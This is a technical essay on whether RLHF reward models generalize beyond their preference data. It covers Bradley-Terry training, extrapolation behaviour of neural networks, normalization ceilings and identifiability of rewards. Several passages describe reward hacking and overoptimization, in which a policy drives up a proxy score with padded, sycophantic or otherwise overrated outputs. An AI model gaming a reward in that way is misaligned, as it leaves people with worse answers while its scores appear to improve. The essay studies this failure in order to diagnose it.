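# Do learned reward models extend concepts beyond their training data, or only fit it locally?

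## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for one to extend a concept?

A reward model is a neural network that scores text roughly as people would. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. To train a chat assistant, developers have it write answers, score them with the reward model, and use an algorithm to shift the assistant toward the kinds of answer that scored well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because nobody has managed to write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers helped them more.

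People judge only a limited set of examples, though, and an assistant in training can soon write text unlike any of them. How accurately the network scores that text depends on what it learned from the judgements. If it learned something like the concept that guided the judges, such as helpfulness or harm, its scores should stay accurate on unfamiliar text. But it may have learned patterns that matched the judgements on those examples, with no reason to expect them to hold elsewhere.

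### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking which one a person preferred. Labellers often rank several responses at once. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT project used rankings of four to nine responses per prompt. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

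To get from labels to scores, developers usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired contests that dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

$$p = \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to lower the average of −log *p* over all the pairs. This loss is about 0.05 for a pair that the network ranks correctly by three points, and about 3 for one it ranks wrongly by the same margin.

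This loss does not determine the absolute level of a reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every *p* unchanged. A reward of 6 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict text. They read the model's internal state at the last token of the response as a vector *h* of several thousand numbers. A final linear layer, the *reward head*, turns that vector into a score, *r* = *w*·*h* + *b*, with one weight for each number. The head has far fewer parameters than the language model, but training normally adjusts both. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model made by adding a linear predictor to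 the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers trained it for a single pass through the comparisons because they found that longer training gave worse results.

A *value classifier* is similar to a reward model. It labels text or actions by a value-laden category, such as harmful or permissible, and learns from examples that people labelled one at a time. Lambert describes a related model, the outcome reward model, which learns from solutions marked right or wrong. The level of a classifier's output is meaningful because it estimates the probability of a category, but otherwise a classifier raises the same question as a reward model.

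### Putting the score to work

The *policy* is the model whose outputs are scored and which developers optimize to score higher. *Best-of-n* improves its output without changing its weights, by drawing *n* responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning instead changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of conversational models in production, describes a Bradley-Terry reward model that guides reinforcement learning. The team also trained a second model that reads both responses together, and used both models to measure progress, partly to guard against *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns high scores with outputs that people would not value.

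The *proxy reward* is the learned score being optimized, and the *gold reward* is the standard it is meant to track. Gold reward normally means human judgement, which is too expensive to collect at every step of an experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. Because the gold model could score any text, they could track gold reward throughout optimization, including during *overoptimization*, when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls.

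*KL divergence* measures how far optimization has carried the policy from its starting point. For each response that the optimized policy writes, take the logarithm of its probability now divided by its probability under the starting policy. The average of those logarithms is the KL divergence, in nats. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-n sampling gives a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats with four samples, 6 with 1,000, and 10 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL to compare methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n does for a similar amount of optimization.

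In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence times a coefficient β. Zhao derives the policy that maximizes this penalized reward on average. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(*r*/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the rewards of two responses differ by four points, the probability of the higher-scoring one relative to the other grows by a factor of about 55 when β is 1, and about 3,000 when β is 0.5. Responses that the starting policy almost never produced can therefore become common.

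The result is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Zhao distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule that links them to labels does not, from concept shift, where the rule changes. Extension is mostly a question about covariate shift, because the answers change while the standard for a good answer stays the same.

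### A toy case: answer length

Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length. Quality rises by one point per 100 words up to 300 words, as the answer becomes complete, and falls by one point per 100 words after that, as padding is added. Suppose also that every answer in the training comparisons is between 50 and 250 words long.

Over that range, "longer is better" and "complete but concise" fit the labels equally well. Both add one point per 100 words, so for any pair of responses they give the same difference in score and therefore the same loss. The average of the two rules also has this loss, and a million more comparisons from the same range would not distinguish any of the three.

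| Answer length (words) | True quality: "complete but concise" | "Longer is better" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 400 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 600 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

For a 600-word answer, "longer is better" predicts a quality of 6, but the true quality is 0. Only differences between scores matter, so the error shows up in comparisons. People would choose a 300-word answer over a 600-word one 95% of the time, while "longer is better" predicts they would choose the 600-word answer 95% of the time. As long as the policy writes answers of 50 to 250 words, best-of-n picks the right answer with any of the three scores. But if the sample includes one 400-word answer, "longer is better" will pick it over a 250-word answer, even though its true quality is 2 and the shorter answer's is 2.5.

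Real reward models also have trouble with length, though not always in the direction the toy suggests. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on grade-school mathematics. Each question had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model that scored only correctness would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often in either version. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance with the concise answers and much better with the padded ones. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, made the opposite mistake and scored short incorrect answers above long correct ones. The curation seems to have replaced one *shortcut* with another. A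 shortcut is a feature that correlates with preference in the training data but isn't the reason for it.

Length is also only partly a shortcut. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that scores rise with length when the added words carry information, and that the rise flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than words). This pattern looks a little like the last column of the table. We would also expect it from a network that tracked information properly, if later words tend to add less of it, so the shape of one curve is not enough to determine what the network has learned.

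### Three hypotheses

*Concept-like extension* is correct scoring outside the training range because the model tracks the property that made the training labels true. In the toy case, such a network scores a 600-word answer at 0, even though training included none, because it responds to completeness and padding. The comparisons cannot have taught it to prefer this reading of the labels. The preference would have to come from elsewhere, and the obvious candidate is the underlying language model, whose pretraining text contains many complaints about long-winded writing. If the hypothesis is right, accuracy should hold up on unfamiliar answers, and a heavily optimized policy should settle near 300 words and stay there. A correct score outside the training range is not enough to show concept-like extension, since a network that gave low scores to everything unfamiliar would also be right at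 600 words but would wrongly give a low score to an excellent answer in an unusual style.

A *local fit* is accurate near the training data and only by chance elsewhere. It need not predict 6, and its scores might flatten or drop depending on details of the network unrelated to quality. If reward models only fit locally, their accuracy should fall with distance from the training data, networks that agree within the training range should disagree beyond it, and a policy optimized against one should drift toward outputs whose scores are too high.

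On the mixed view the internal representation holds the concept, while the reward head reads it by a local fit. Suppose the internal state contains two quantities: *L*, the length in hundreds of words, and *C*, how complete and concise the answer is, in points of true quality. The head computes

$$r = w_L L + w_C C$$

On every training answer *L* equals *C*, so the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, and any pair that adds up to 1 is optimal. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent (the standard training method, which moves each weight in whatever direction lowers the loss) raises them together and stops at one half each. The last column of the table shows this case, where a 600-word answer scores the same as a 300-word one. The network already represents the concept, so a modest number of comparisons between 300-word and 600-word answers would correct the score by moving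 the weights to 0 and 1, without changing anything below the head. The mixed view predicts that such a small change would be enough, but the view that reward models only fit their training data locally does not.

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks trained on images with misleading backgrounds also learned the features of the object, but their last layer put too much weight on the background. Retraining only that layer matched or beat more elaborate remedies. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that one such remedy, a training method called group DRO, helps mostly by improving the last layer's weights and only slightly by improving the features.

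The evidence for reward models is patchier. Fein and colleagues found the direction in the internal state that separates padded from concise answers and removed it just before the reward head, which is close to setting *w<sub>L</sub>* to zero. This reduced the length bias without hurting accuracy on the concise answers. The same operation barely reduced sycophancy (rewarding agreement with the user) or bias toward the style of particular language models, so the one-bad-weight explanation fits some faults but not others. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a linear head on a frozen vision-language model (one whose weights stay fixed) makes a strong reward model, and that the choice of training comparisons determines which signals the head extracts.

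Refitting has limits, however. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) fitted new heads to the internal states of a general language model with 27 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.186, compared with 0.078 for Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had fine-tuned all of it on preferences. The comparison was uneven because the new head had only 1,600 labels to learn from. Still, the result suggests that preference training can do more than reweight what a language model already represents.

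### Two senses of "piecewise"

People sometimes describe a local fit as "piecewise", and the word covers two claims that are easy to run together.

Taken literally, "fitting locally" describes how a network computes. Many networks use a unit called the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) explain in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* that a network of such units divides the space of inputs into flat-sided tiles and applies one linear formula, plus a constant, within each. The formulas must agree at the borders between tiles, so they tightly constrain one another. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and hence most reward models, contain networks of this kind, but the analysis does not fully cover them.

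Loosely, "piecewise" means that a network works by a collection of separate rules of thumb. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something like this in language models doing arithmetic. One neuron in Llama3-8B activated on subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Many such neurons each slightly boosted the right answer, and together they explained most of the model's accuracy. The team called this a "bag of heuristics", distinct from both a general algorithm and memorization.

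Literal pieces do not imply a bag of heuristics. The true quality function in the toy case is itself piecewise linear: with *x* for length in hundreds of words, it is *x* − 2·max(0, *x* − 3), which a couple of ReLU units can compute exactly. A trained example comes from Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, who taught a network with one layer of 256 ReLU units to add numbers modulo 97, that is, to give the remainder of the sum after division by 97. It saw 30% of the 9,409 possible sums and got 99.98% of the others right. Its weights had organized themselves into waves of matching frequency, one shared method for all the sums. (The held-out sums used the same 97 numbers, so this is a rule that fills gaps in a table. It is no evidence about numbers outside the table.)

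Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026), in *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, conflate the two senses when they infer from the tiles that a network "learns no law". Swaroop's network is a counterexample. The 2026 paper does report a real failure of extension, in which a network that had fitted an oscillator closely went wrong once the force driving the oscillator changed. But that network was an LSTM, a recurrent design that in its standard form uses smooth units, so flat tiles can hardly explain the failure. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a similar failure in a model that predicted planetary orbits very well. When the researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces, its predictions followed a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the task. Whatever units a network has, it takes experiments to find out whether it works by rules of thumb.

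The toy formula shows why training can leave the matter open. The score is *x* − *c*·max(0, *x* − 3), where the true score has *c* = 2, "longer is better" has *c* = 0, and their average has *c* = 1. Every training answer is shorter than 300 words, so the second term is always zero. The value of *c* therefore never affects the loss, and training on the comparisons never changes *c*.

### How to tell the hypotheses apart

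Researchers can test whether a reward model extends a concept in three ways. First, they can shift the data, scoring answers on new subjects, in new styles or at new lengths and checking the results against labels they trust. Failure is evidence against concept-like extension, but it does not show whether the representation or the head is at fault. Second, they can apply optimization pressure by training a policy against the reward model. This is a harsher test because training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, which a fixed test set includes only by chance. Third, they can inspect internal states, for instance with *probes*, small classifiers that test what can be read from those states. A probe can find a concept that the head ignores, which distinguishes the mixed view from a plain local fit, but finding a concept does not show that the score depends on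 it. A reward model that does well on one test may still do poorly on another. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, higher accuracy on preference pairs did not always lead to better best-of-n choices, and retraining on the policy's own outputs improved those choices but lowered benchmark accuracy.

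## What does a neural network compute outside the range of its training data?

Training controls what a network computes near its data. Farther from the data, the output depends on the architecture and on the weights that training happened to produce. Mathematicians can say a good deal about this output for simple networks, and some of their results carry over to reward models, which are more complex.

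### The last piece never ends

A ReLU network applies a single linear formula within each of the tiles that Balestriero and colleagues describe. The borders between tiles lie where a unit switches between zero and a positive output.

A finite network divides an infinite input space into finitely many tiles, so some of the tiles must be infinite. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that if you keep scaling up any input, it eventually enters a tile that it never leaves. From there the output changes at a constant rate. As a result, a classifier's confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. Suppose the score for "harmful" pulls ahead of the score for "permissible" by one point per unit of distance. The classifier's confidence is 73% after one unit, 99.3% after five and 99.995% after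 ten, though it has no training data at any of these points. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

"Eventually" might mean very far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that it usually doesn't. Their theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network with squared-error loss in an idealized limit, where the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitely small steps. Pick any direction *v* from the origin and move out along it by a distance *t*. For any further step *h*,

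$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where β<sub>v</sub> is a constant slope for that direction. The remaining error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. In experiments with ordinary networks, of various depths and widths, predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range. The networks therefore went wrong on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

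Suppose a network has learned *x*² from inputs up to 4, and its last linear piece passes through (3, 9) and (4, 16), so it follows the line 7*x* − 12. At *x* = 10 it gives 58, but the correct value is 100. The shortfall is (*x* − 3)(*x* − 4), which is 2 at *x* = 5, 42 at *x* = 10 and 272 at *x* = 20.

If the target is linear, continuing in a straight line is correct. Xu and colleagues prove that the network then learns the target everywhere, given enough data and a training distribution that includes points in every direction from the origin. When they allowed only positive values for some coordinates, or held one coordinate fixed, networks extrapolated poorly even on linear targets. They suggest that this is one reason spurious correlations are harmful. If every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, the collection has no examples in the direction "camel without desert".

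### Accurate inside, wrong outside

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that this failure is general and that more data cannot cure it. They begin inside the training range. If a straight piece of width *h* meets a curve at both ends, the gap between them is at most

$$\frac{h^2 \max|f''|}{8}.$$

The second derivative of *x*² is 2, so a piece of width 1 is off by up to 0.25. The piece in the example is off by this much at *x* = 3.5, where it gives 12.5 instead of 12.25. Halving the width of the pieces divides the error by four, so a network with enough well-placed pieces has almost no error on any test drawn from the training range. Finer pieces hardly help outside that range. Even if they were infinitely narrow, the last piece would continue in a straight line with the curve's slope at *x* = 4, and the prediction at *x* = 10 would be 64 instead of 100.

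One of their experiments separates the effect of the number of pieces from the effect of their placement. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of fixed width, which allowed at most 12 breakpoints, on evenly spaced samples of *x*² between −3 and 3. With 5 samples, the trained network used 10 breakpoints and had an error of 0.399. With 150 samples, it used all 12 and had an error of 0.052. Two extra breakpoints can't explain this roughly eightfold improvement, most of which came from better placement. Because all the samples lie between −3 and 3, nothing in the training data favors placing breakpoints outside that range.

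Current language models mostly use smoother units than ReLU. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists SiLU as the default for Llama models, and SiLU closely resembles GELU, which Rocha and colleagues tested. A single GELU unit is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones, but the output of a GELU network usually keeps changing almost linearly in both directions. In their 64-unit network for *x*², the 34 units with positive input weights dominated the output at large positive *x*, and the other 30 dominated it at large negative *x*. The network returned roughly 1,100 at *x* = 200 and 1,200 at *x* = −200, while the correct value for both is 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 behaved this way. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

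Rocha and colleagues conclude from this and similar evidence about logical rules that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its representation is "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism behind the data, meaning that the parts of the representation, and the ways they combine, match those of the mechanism on every possible input. Their best evidence is that a ReLU network extends the function |*x*|, which consists of two straight pieces, with essentially no error when its training range includes the corner at zero. The training data must also include every bend. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not produce the other forty-seven, although it could represent them all. The answer-length example fails this second condition because its bend lies beyond the longest training answer.

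The success with |*x*| suggests that the failures are probably not due to too little data or poor optimization. But a reward model doesn't need to be exact. The line that gives 58 at *x* = 10 gives 51 at *x* = 9, so it still ranks the two inputs correctly, and best-of-*n* would make the same choice with the line as with the true function. Gap sizes do matter in reinforcement learning, but a gap that is too small in the right direction mostly just weakens the push toward good outputs. The serious errors occur where true quality turns downward and the last piece does not. Rocha and colleagues would also accept a fitted network as a counterexample only if it matched the truth exactly, without degrading, on a shift that an adversary chose, a standard few human judges would meet.

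### Falling back to a constant

Larger networks show a different pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift toward a single value. This value is close to the best guess a network could make without using the input, which is the average label under squared error, or the class frequencies for a classifier.

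They trained on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and then shifted the inputs, for example by replacing photographs with sketches or blurring faces. To measure the shift, they trained a small classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant it could not tell them apart, and 1 meant it always could. As the score rose, the predictions moved closer to the constant. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers. The evidence from text is the weakest because, to make the shift larger, they kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified, and classifiers tend to be less confident about their mistakes even without a shift.

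Their explanation is that training tunes each layer's weights to the features that are common in the data. An unfamiliar input has fewer of these features, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the output depends mainly on the layers' built-in constants. In the networks they examined, those constants together produced an output close to the best constant guess.

They also report exceptions. An attack that altered images of digits to fool a classifier pushed predictions away from the constant, and the internal signals grew. A model that estimated age from faces behaved as expected on blurred pictures but gave higher ages on pictures with speckled noise. They suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

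Rocha and colleagues accept that both patterns occur. They expect runaway predictions from networks that have low-dimensional inputs, unbounded outputs and no *normalization* (a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard size), and constant predictions from most others. These properties can't fully explain the difference, because Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinking in networks without normalization. The kind of shift seems to matter at least as much. Scaling an input up, as in the theorems, strengthens every feature the network uses, while blurring removes features. The results on faces fit this explanation well, since the same model fell back to the constant in one case and overshot in the other.

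If that holds for reward models, text that lacks the usual features, such as garbled output, should get a middling default score. Text with an unusual amount of something the model rewards, such as confident phrasing, should get a score that keeps rising with that amount. Optimization tends to produce the second kind of text. But Rocha and colleagues call the default score in some respects the more dangerous failure, because a plausible score arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

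The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, so it's unclear what constant a reward model trained with it should default to. A reward model that reverts to a constant will give two unfamiliar responses the same score, but how either compares with a familiar one depends on the constant. If the constant is in the middle of the usual range, gibberish will score higher than a mediocre but honest answer.

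Training data can shift such a default substantially in language models. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from Llama 2 7B to give 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones. They called a question unfamiliar if the original language model did badly on it. Half the answers to familiar training questions were correct, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were all correct in one version of the data and all incorrect in the other. On unfamiliar test questions, predictions drifted toward 1 in the first version and toward 0 in the second. The unfamiliar examples alone therefore set the default, and a developer could choose it. In later experiments with biographies and plot summaries, the team found that overestimates harmed the policy more than underestimates, and that reward models that avoided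 overestimates led to more factual text. However, the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the experiment provides evidence about gaps in a model's knowledge but little about new kinds of text.

### What is "far" for a piece of text?

The scaling in the theorems has no direct counterpart in a language model, which looks up each token in a fixed list of vectors. A numeric input can be ten times larger than anything in the training data, but no text input amounts to ten times "helpful". Only the length of a text can grow, up to the model's limit.

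Researchers have therefore measured distance in other ways, and the measures can disagree. Kang and colleagues note that the classifier they used in 2023 can rate a test set as distant when it contains just one type of example from the training data, because such a set is easy to pick out. The model may still handle those examples well.

One can also measure distance between internal states. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the average state on ordinary preference data, relative to how much those states vary in that direction. A small step therefore counts as far in a direction where the states hardly vary. The library uses this distance to flag states that an experimenter has altered into something the model would never produce.

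*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) relates failure to directions in another space, which describes how a network's output responds to small changes in its weights. The theory predicts failure when a new input depends on directions that the training examples don't cover. In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits had relatively high accuracy on printed 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 but poor accuracy on printed 6, 7 and 9. A single overall distance between handwriting and print would not predict this difference between digits.

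For a reward model, an answer's distance from the training data is probably best measured in the model's internal state, because the head computes the reward from that state alone. By that measure, a very long answer in plain prose might be close to the training data, while a short answer that combines two familiar features for the first time might be far from it.

### A ceiling on the score

Whatever "far" means, the score of a typical reward model can't grow linearly forever. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) introduced this method, which divides each of the *d* numbers in a state by their root mean square, then multiplies each by a learned gain. Before the gains are applied, the vector always has length √*d*. In the reward models that Nadaf studied,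 the final normalization comes just before the head.

Call the state before normalization *a*, and let *u* be the list of head weights after multiplying each by its gain. The score is then

$$r = b + \sqrt{d}\,\frac{u \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert} = b + \sqrt{d}\,\lVert u \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between *u* and *a*. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the score always stays within √*d*‖*u*‖ of *b*. Doubling every number in *a* leaves it unchanged. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) uses the same argument for networks that estimate the value of actions in simulated control tasks. Without normalization, the estimates could spiral upward for actions absent from the data, and adding it stopped this.

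The ceiling is high, though. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in Nadaf's study, has states of 4,096 numbers, so √*d* is 64. Hugging Face's default for Llama draws initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. With weights of that size and gains of 1, ‖*u*‖ is about 1.3 and the ceiling is about 82 points above *b*. Training changes the weights, so this is only a rough guide. Nadaf found average gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 points between preferred and rejected responses, depending on the category, and a 9-point gap means a predicted probability of 99.99% that the higher-scoring response is preferred. An overrated response can therefore win while its score is still far below the ceiling.

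The formula also shows how a score approaches the ceiling. Suppose the state starts at right angles to *u*, and a policy's outputs add an increasing amount of one feature that points along *u*. When the added part is *t* times as long as the original state, the score has covered *t*/√(1 + *t*²) of the distance from *b* to the ceiling. This is 10% at *t* = 0.1, 45% at *t* = 0.5, 71% at *t* = 1 and 98% at *t* = 5. The score rises almost linearly at first, so over a modest range a normalized reward model can extrapolate much as unnormalized networks do in the theorems, before its score flattens.

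Normalization can help even when it comes earlier in the network. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied layer normalization, a close relative of RMSNorm. They prove that in infinitely wide, fully trained networks, one such layer anywhere keeps the average output bounded on every input, while without it some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. They also trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on larger proteins than any in the training data. Networks with normalization explained 50% of the variance, compared with 31% without it. On proteins in the original size range, the figures were 60% and 58%. Ziomek and colleagues note that a bounded prediction can still be wrong, as it is when the prediction levels off but the true trend continues.

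### When a linear head is enough

The best reply to Rocha and colleagues comes from the success of networks on linear targets. If the network receives *z* = *x*² as its input, the earlier points (3, 9) and (4, 16) become (9, 9) and (16, 16). The line through them is *z*, which gives 100 at *x* = 10. The data are the same and the fitted part is still a straight line, but the input feature now includes the squaring.

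Xu and colleagues propose a general explanation for successful extrapolation, in which the target splits into a step that computes features and a simpler, ideally linear, step that the network can extend. In one test, networks predicted the motion of bodies under gravity. Networks given only masses, positions and velocities did badly at new masses and distances. They did better when the researchers supplied the gravitational term for each pair of bodies, which added no information but left only nearly linear steps to learn.

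In a reward model, the language model computes the features and the head takes the linear step. If pretraining has produced features in which helpfulness or harm is nearly linear, a head that developers fit to a narrow set of comparisons may score very different text correctly. Nobody has to know a formula for helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why pretrained language models cope better with shifted data. (Where such features come from is a question for a later section.)

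Rocha and colleagues answer this with their rule that an output inherits the limits of every fitted component on the path that leads to it. The language model is one of those components, and something still has to compute *z* = 100 when *x* = 10. The reward model's score therefore inherits the language model's limits, but those limits come from the pretraining data, which cover far more kinds of text than any collection of preference pairs. A legal memo or a poem in Welsh may be very different from the text in the comparisons but similar to text the language model has seen. Pretrained features don't make the score exact everywhere, but they may keep it accurate much further beyond the comparisons.

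The features also have to be the right ones. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with the sine function. With sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs, the target is linear in the inputs and the fit extends correctly. But a polynomial can match the sine so closely between −π and π that data from that range can't distinguish the two, and they diverge outside it. In general, infinitely many processes match to any precision on a given finite window and differ arbitrarily beyond it.

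Even with the right features, those features have to vary separately across the comparisons. For a purely linear head, the differences between paired responses only need to span all the feature directions. This is a weaker condition than the one in the theorem of Xu and colleagues, which requires data in every direction from the origin. The toy case doesn't meet the weaker condition, because length and completeness always rise together in the training answers.

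## Do human comparisons settle how a reward should extend?

In the toy case, the comparisons don't determine the reward because every training answer is short. Comparisons also leave other things open, some of which no amount of similar data would settle. Whether that matters depends on how developers use the scores.

### Harmless gaps and harmful ones

Zhao shows that the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if every score for a prompt shifts by a constant. That constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the comparisons determine the scores only up to an arbitrary function of the prompt. One reward model might give answers about cooking scores near 2 and answers about tax law scores near −7, while another does the reverse, and both could fit the labels equally well.

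This freedom is harmless for training a policy. Best-of-*n* only ranks responses to the same prompt, and adding a constant *C* to all their rewards doesn't change the ranking. In the formula for the optimal penalized policy, the constant multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, exp(*C*/β), which normalization cancels.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether ambiguity about the reward matters. The ambiguity is harmless if all reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy. The test assumes unlimited data, so any ambiguity it finds is not due to a small sample. Skalse and colleagues apply it to sequential tasks in fully specified environments. They find, for instance,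 that the reward for an impossible event can take any value, which is harmless only while the event stays impossible. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is a response that the policy never writes, but optimization changes what the policy writes.

A gap fails the test if, for example, a prompt has four responses and people compare A with B and C with D, but never a response from one pair with one from the other. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, and C beats D equally often.

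| Response | One set of scores | C and D raised by 5 | C and D lowered by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 6 | −4 |
| D | 0 | 5 | −5 |

All three columns have the same loss. But the second implies that people would choose D over A 98% of the time, and the third implies that they would choose B over C just as often. Best-of-*n* would pick C with the second column's scores and A with the third's. A few comparisons between A and C would settle which should score higher. Without them, the order depends on how the network tends to generalize.

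Preference datasets consist mostly of such disconnected pairs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with chatbot arenas, where people compare the answers of competing models. One arena ranked 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons, so the average model took part in more than 26,000, while a typical response in reward modeling takes part in one. Estimating *N* separate scores from random pairings requires on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons. For 20,000 responses, that is about 200,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors, but a dataset that uses each response in one pair contains only 10,000. Rankings of several responses, like those in the InstructGPT project, connect more responses to each other, but only within the same prompt.

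The network makes up for the missing connections. It computes every score from shared features and weights, so it can't add 5 to C and D while leaving A and B alone unless some feature separates them. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained this way learns the true preference probabilities, given enough data, if the true reward is a smooth function of a fixed embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text). For realistic embeddings, though, the guarantee is very weak. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

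$$n^{-s/(s+d)},$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons, *d* is the length of the embedding, and *s* is larger for smoother and more regular targets. With *s* = 2 and *d* = 4,096, doubling the data lowers the bound by about 0.03%. Reward models learn much faster than that, presumably because pretraining has already arranged the embedding in a useful way.

Sun and colleagues also argue that comparing only responses to the same prompt has no inherent advantage. A labeller could also judge whether one question was answered better than another. Such judgements would connect the separate pairs and determine the prompt-only constants too, but they would not help with a kind of response absent from the data.

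### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn the idea of disconnected comparisons into a number that developers can compute. They start with the *margin*, which is the difference between the scores of two responses *y* and *y*′ to a prompt *x*:

$$\Delta_r(x; y, y') = r(x,y) - r(x,y').$$

A learned score ranks a pair correctly whenever the error in its margin is smaller than the true margin. If the true margin is 2 and the error is at most 1.5, the learned margin lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so the ranking is still correct. If the true margin is 1, the same error can reverse the ranking.

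*Connectivity* measures how well the training comparisons control that error on the responses that matter at test time. Take two score functions *f* and *g* that the model could learn. Find how much their margins differ on the training pairs, then how much the functions differ on the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest ratio that any two functions give:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}[f-g]}.$$

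Taking the variance within each prompt removes constants that depend only on the prompt. If two learnable functions agree on every training pair but disagree on the test responses, λ is zero. This happens with the columns of the table above, and with "longer is better" and "complete but concise" when the training answers are short and the test includes long ones. For a linear head, λ depends on the direction in feature space along which the training pairs vary least. In the toy case, where length and completeness always rise together, the training pairs do not vary along one direction.

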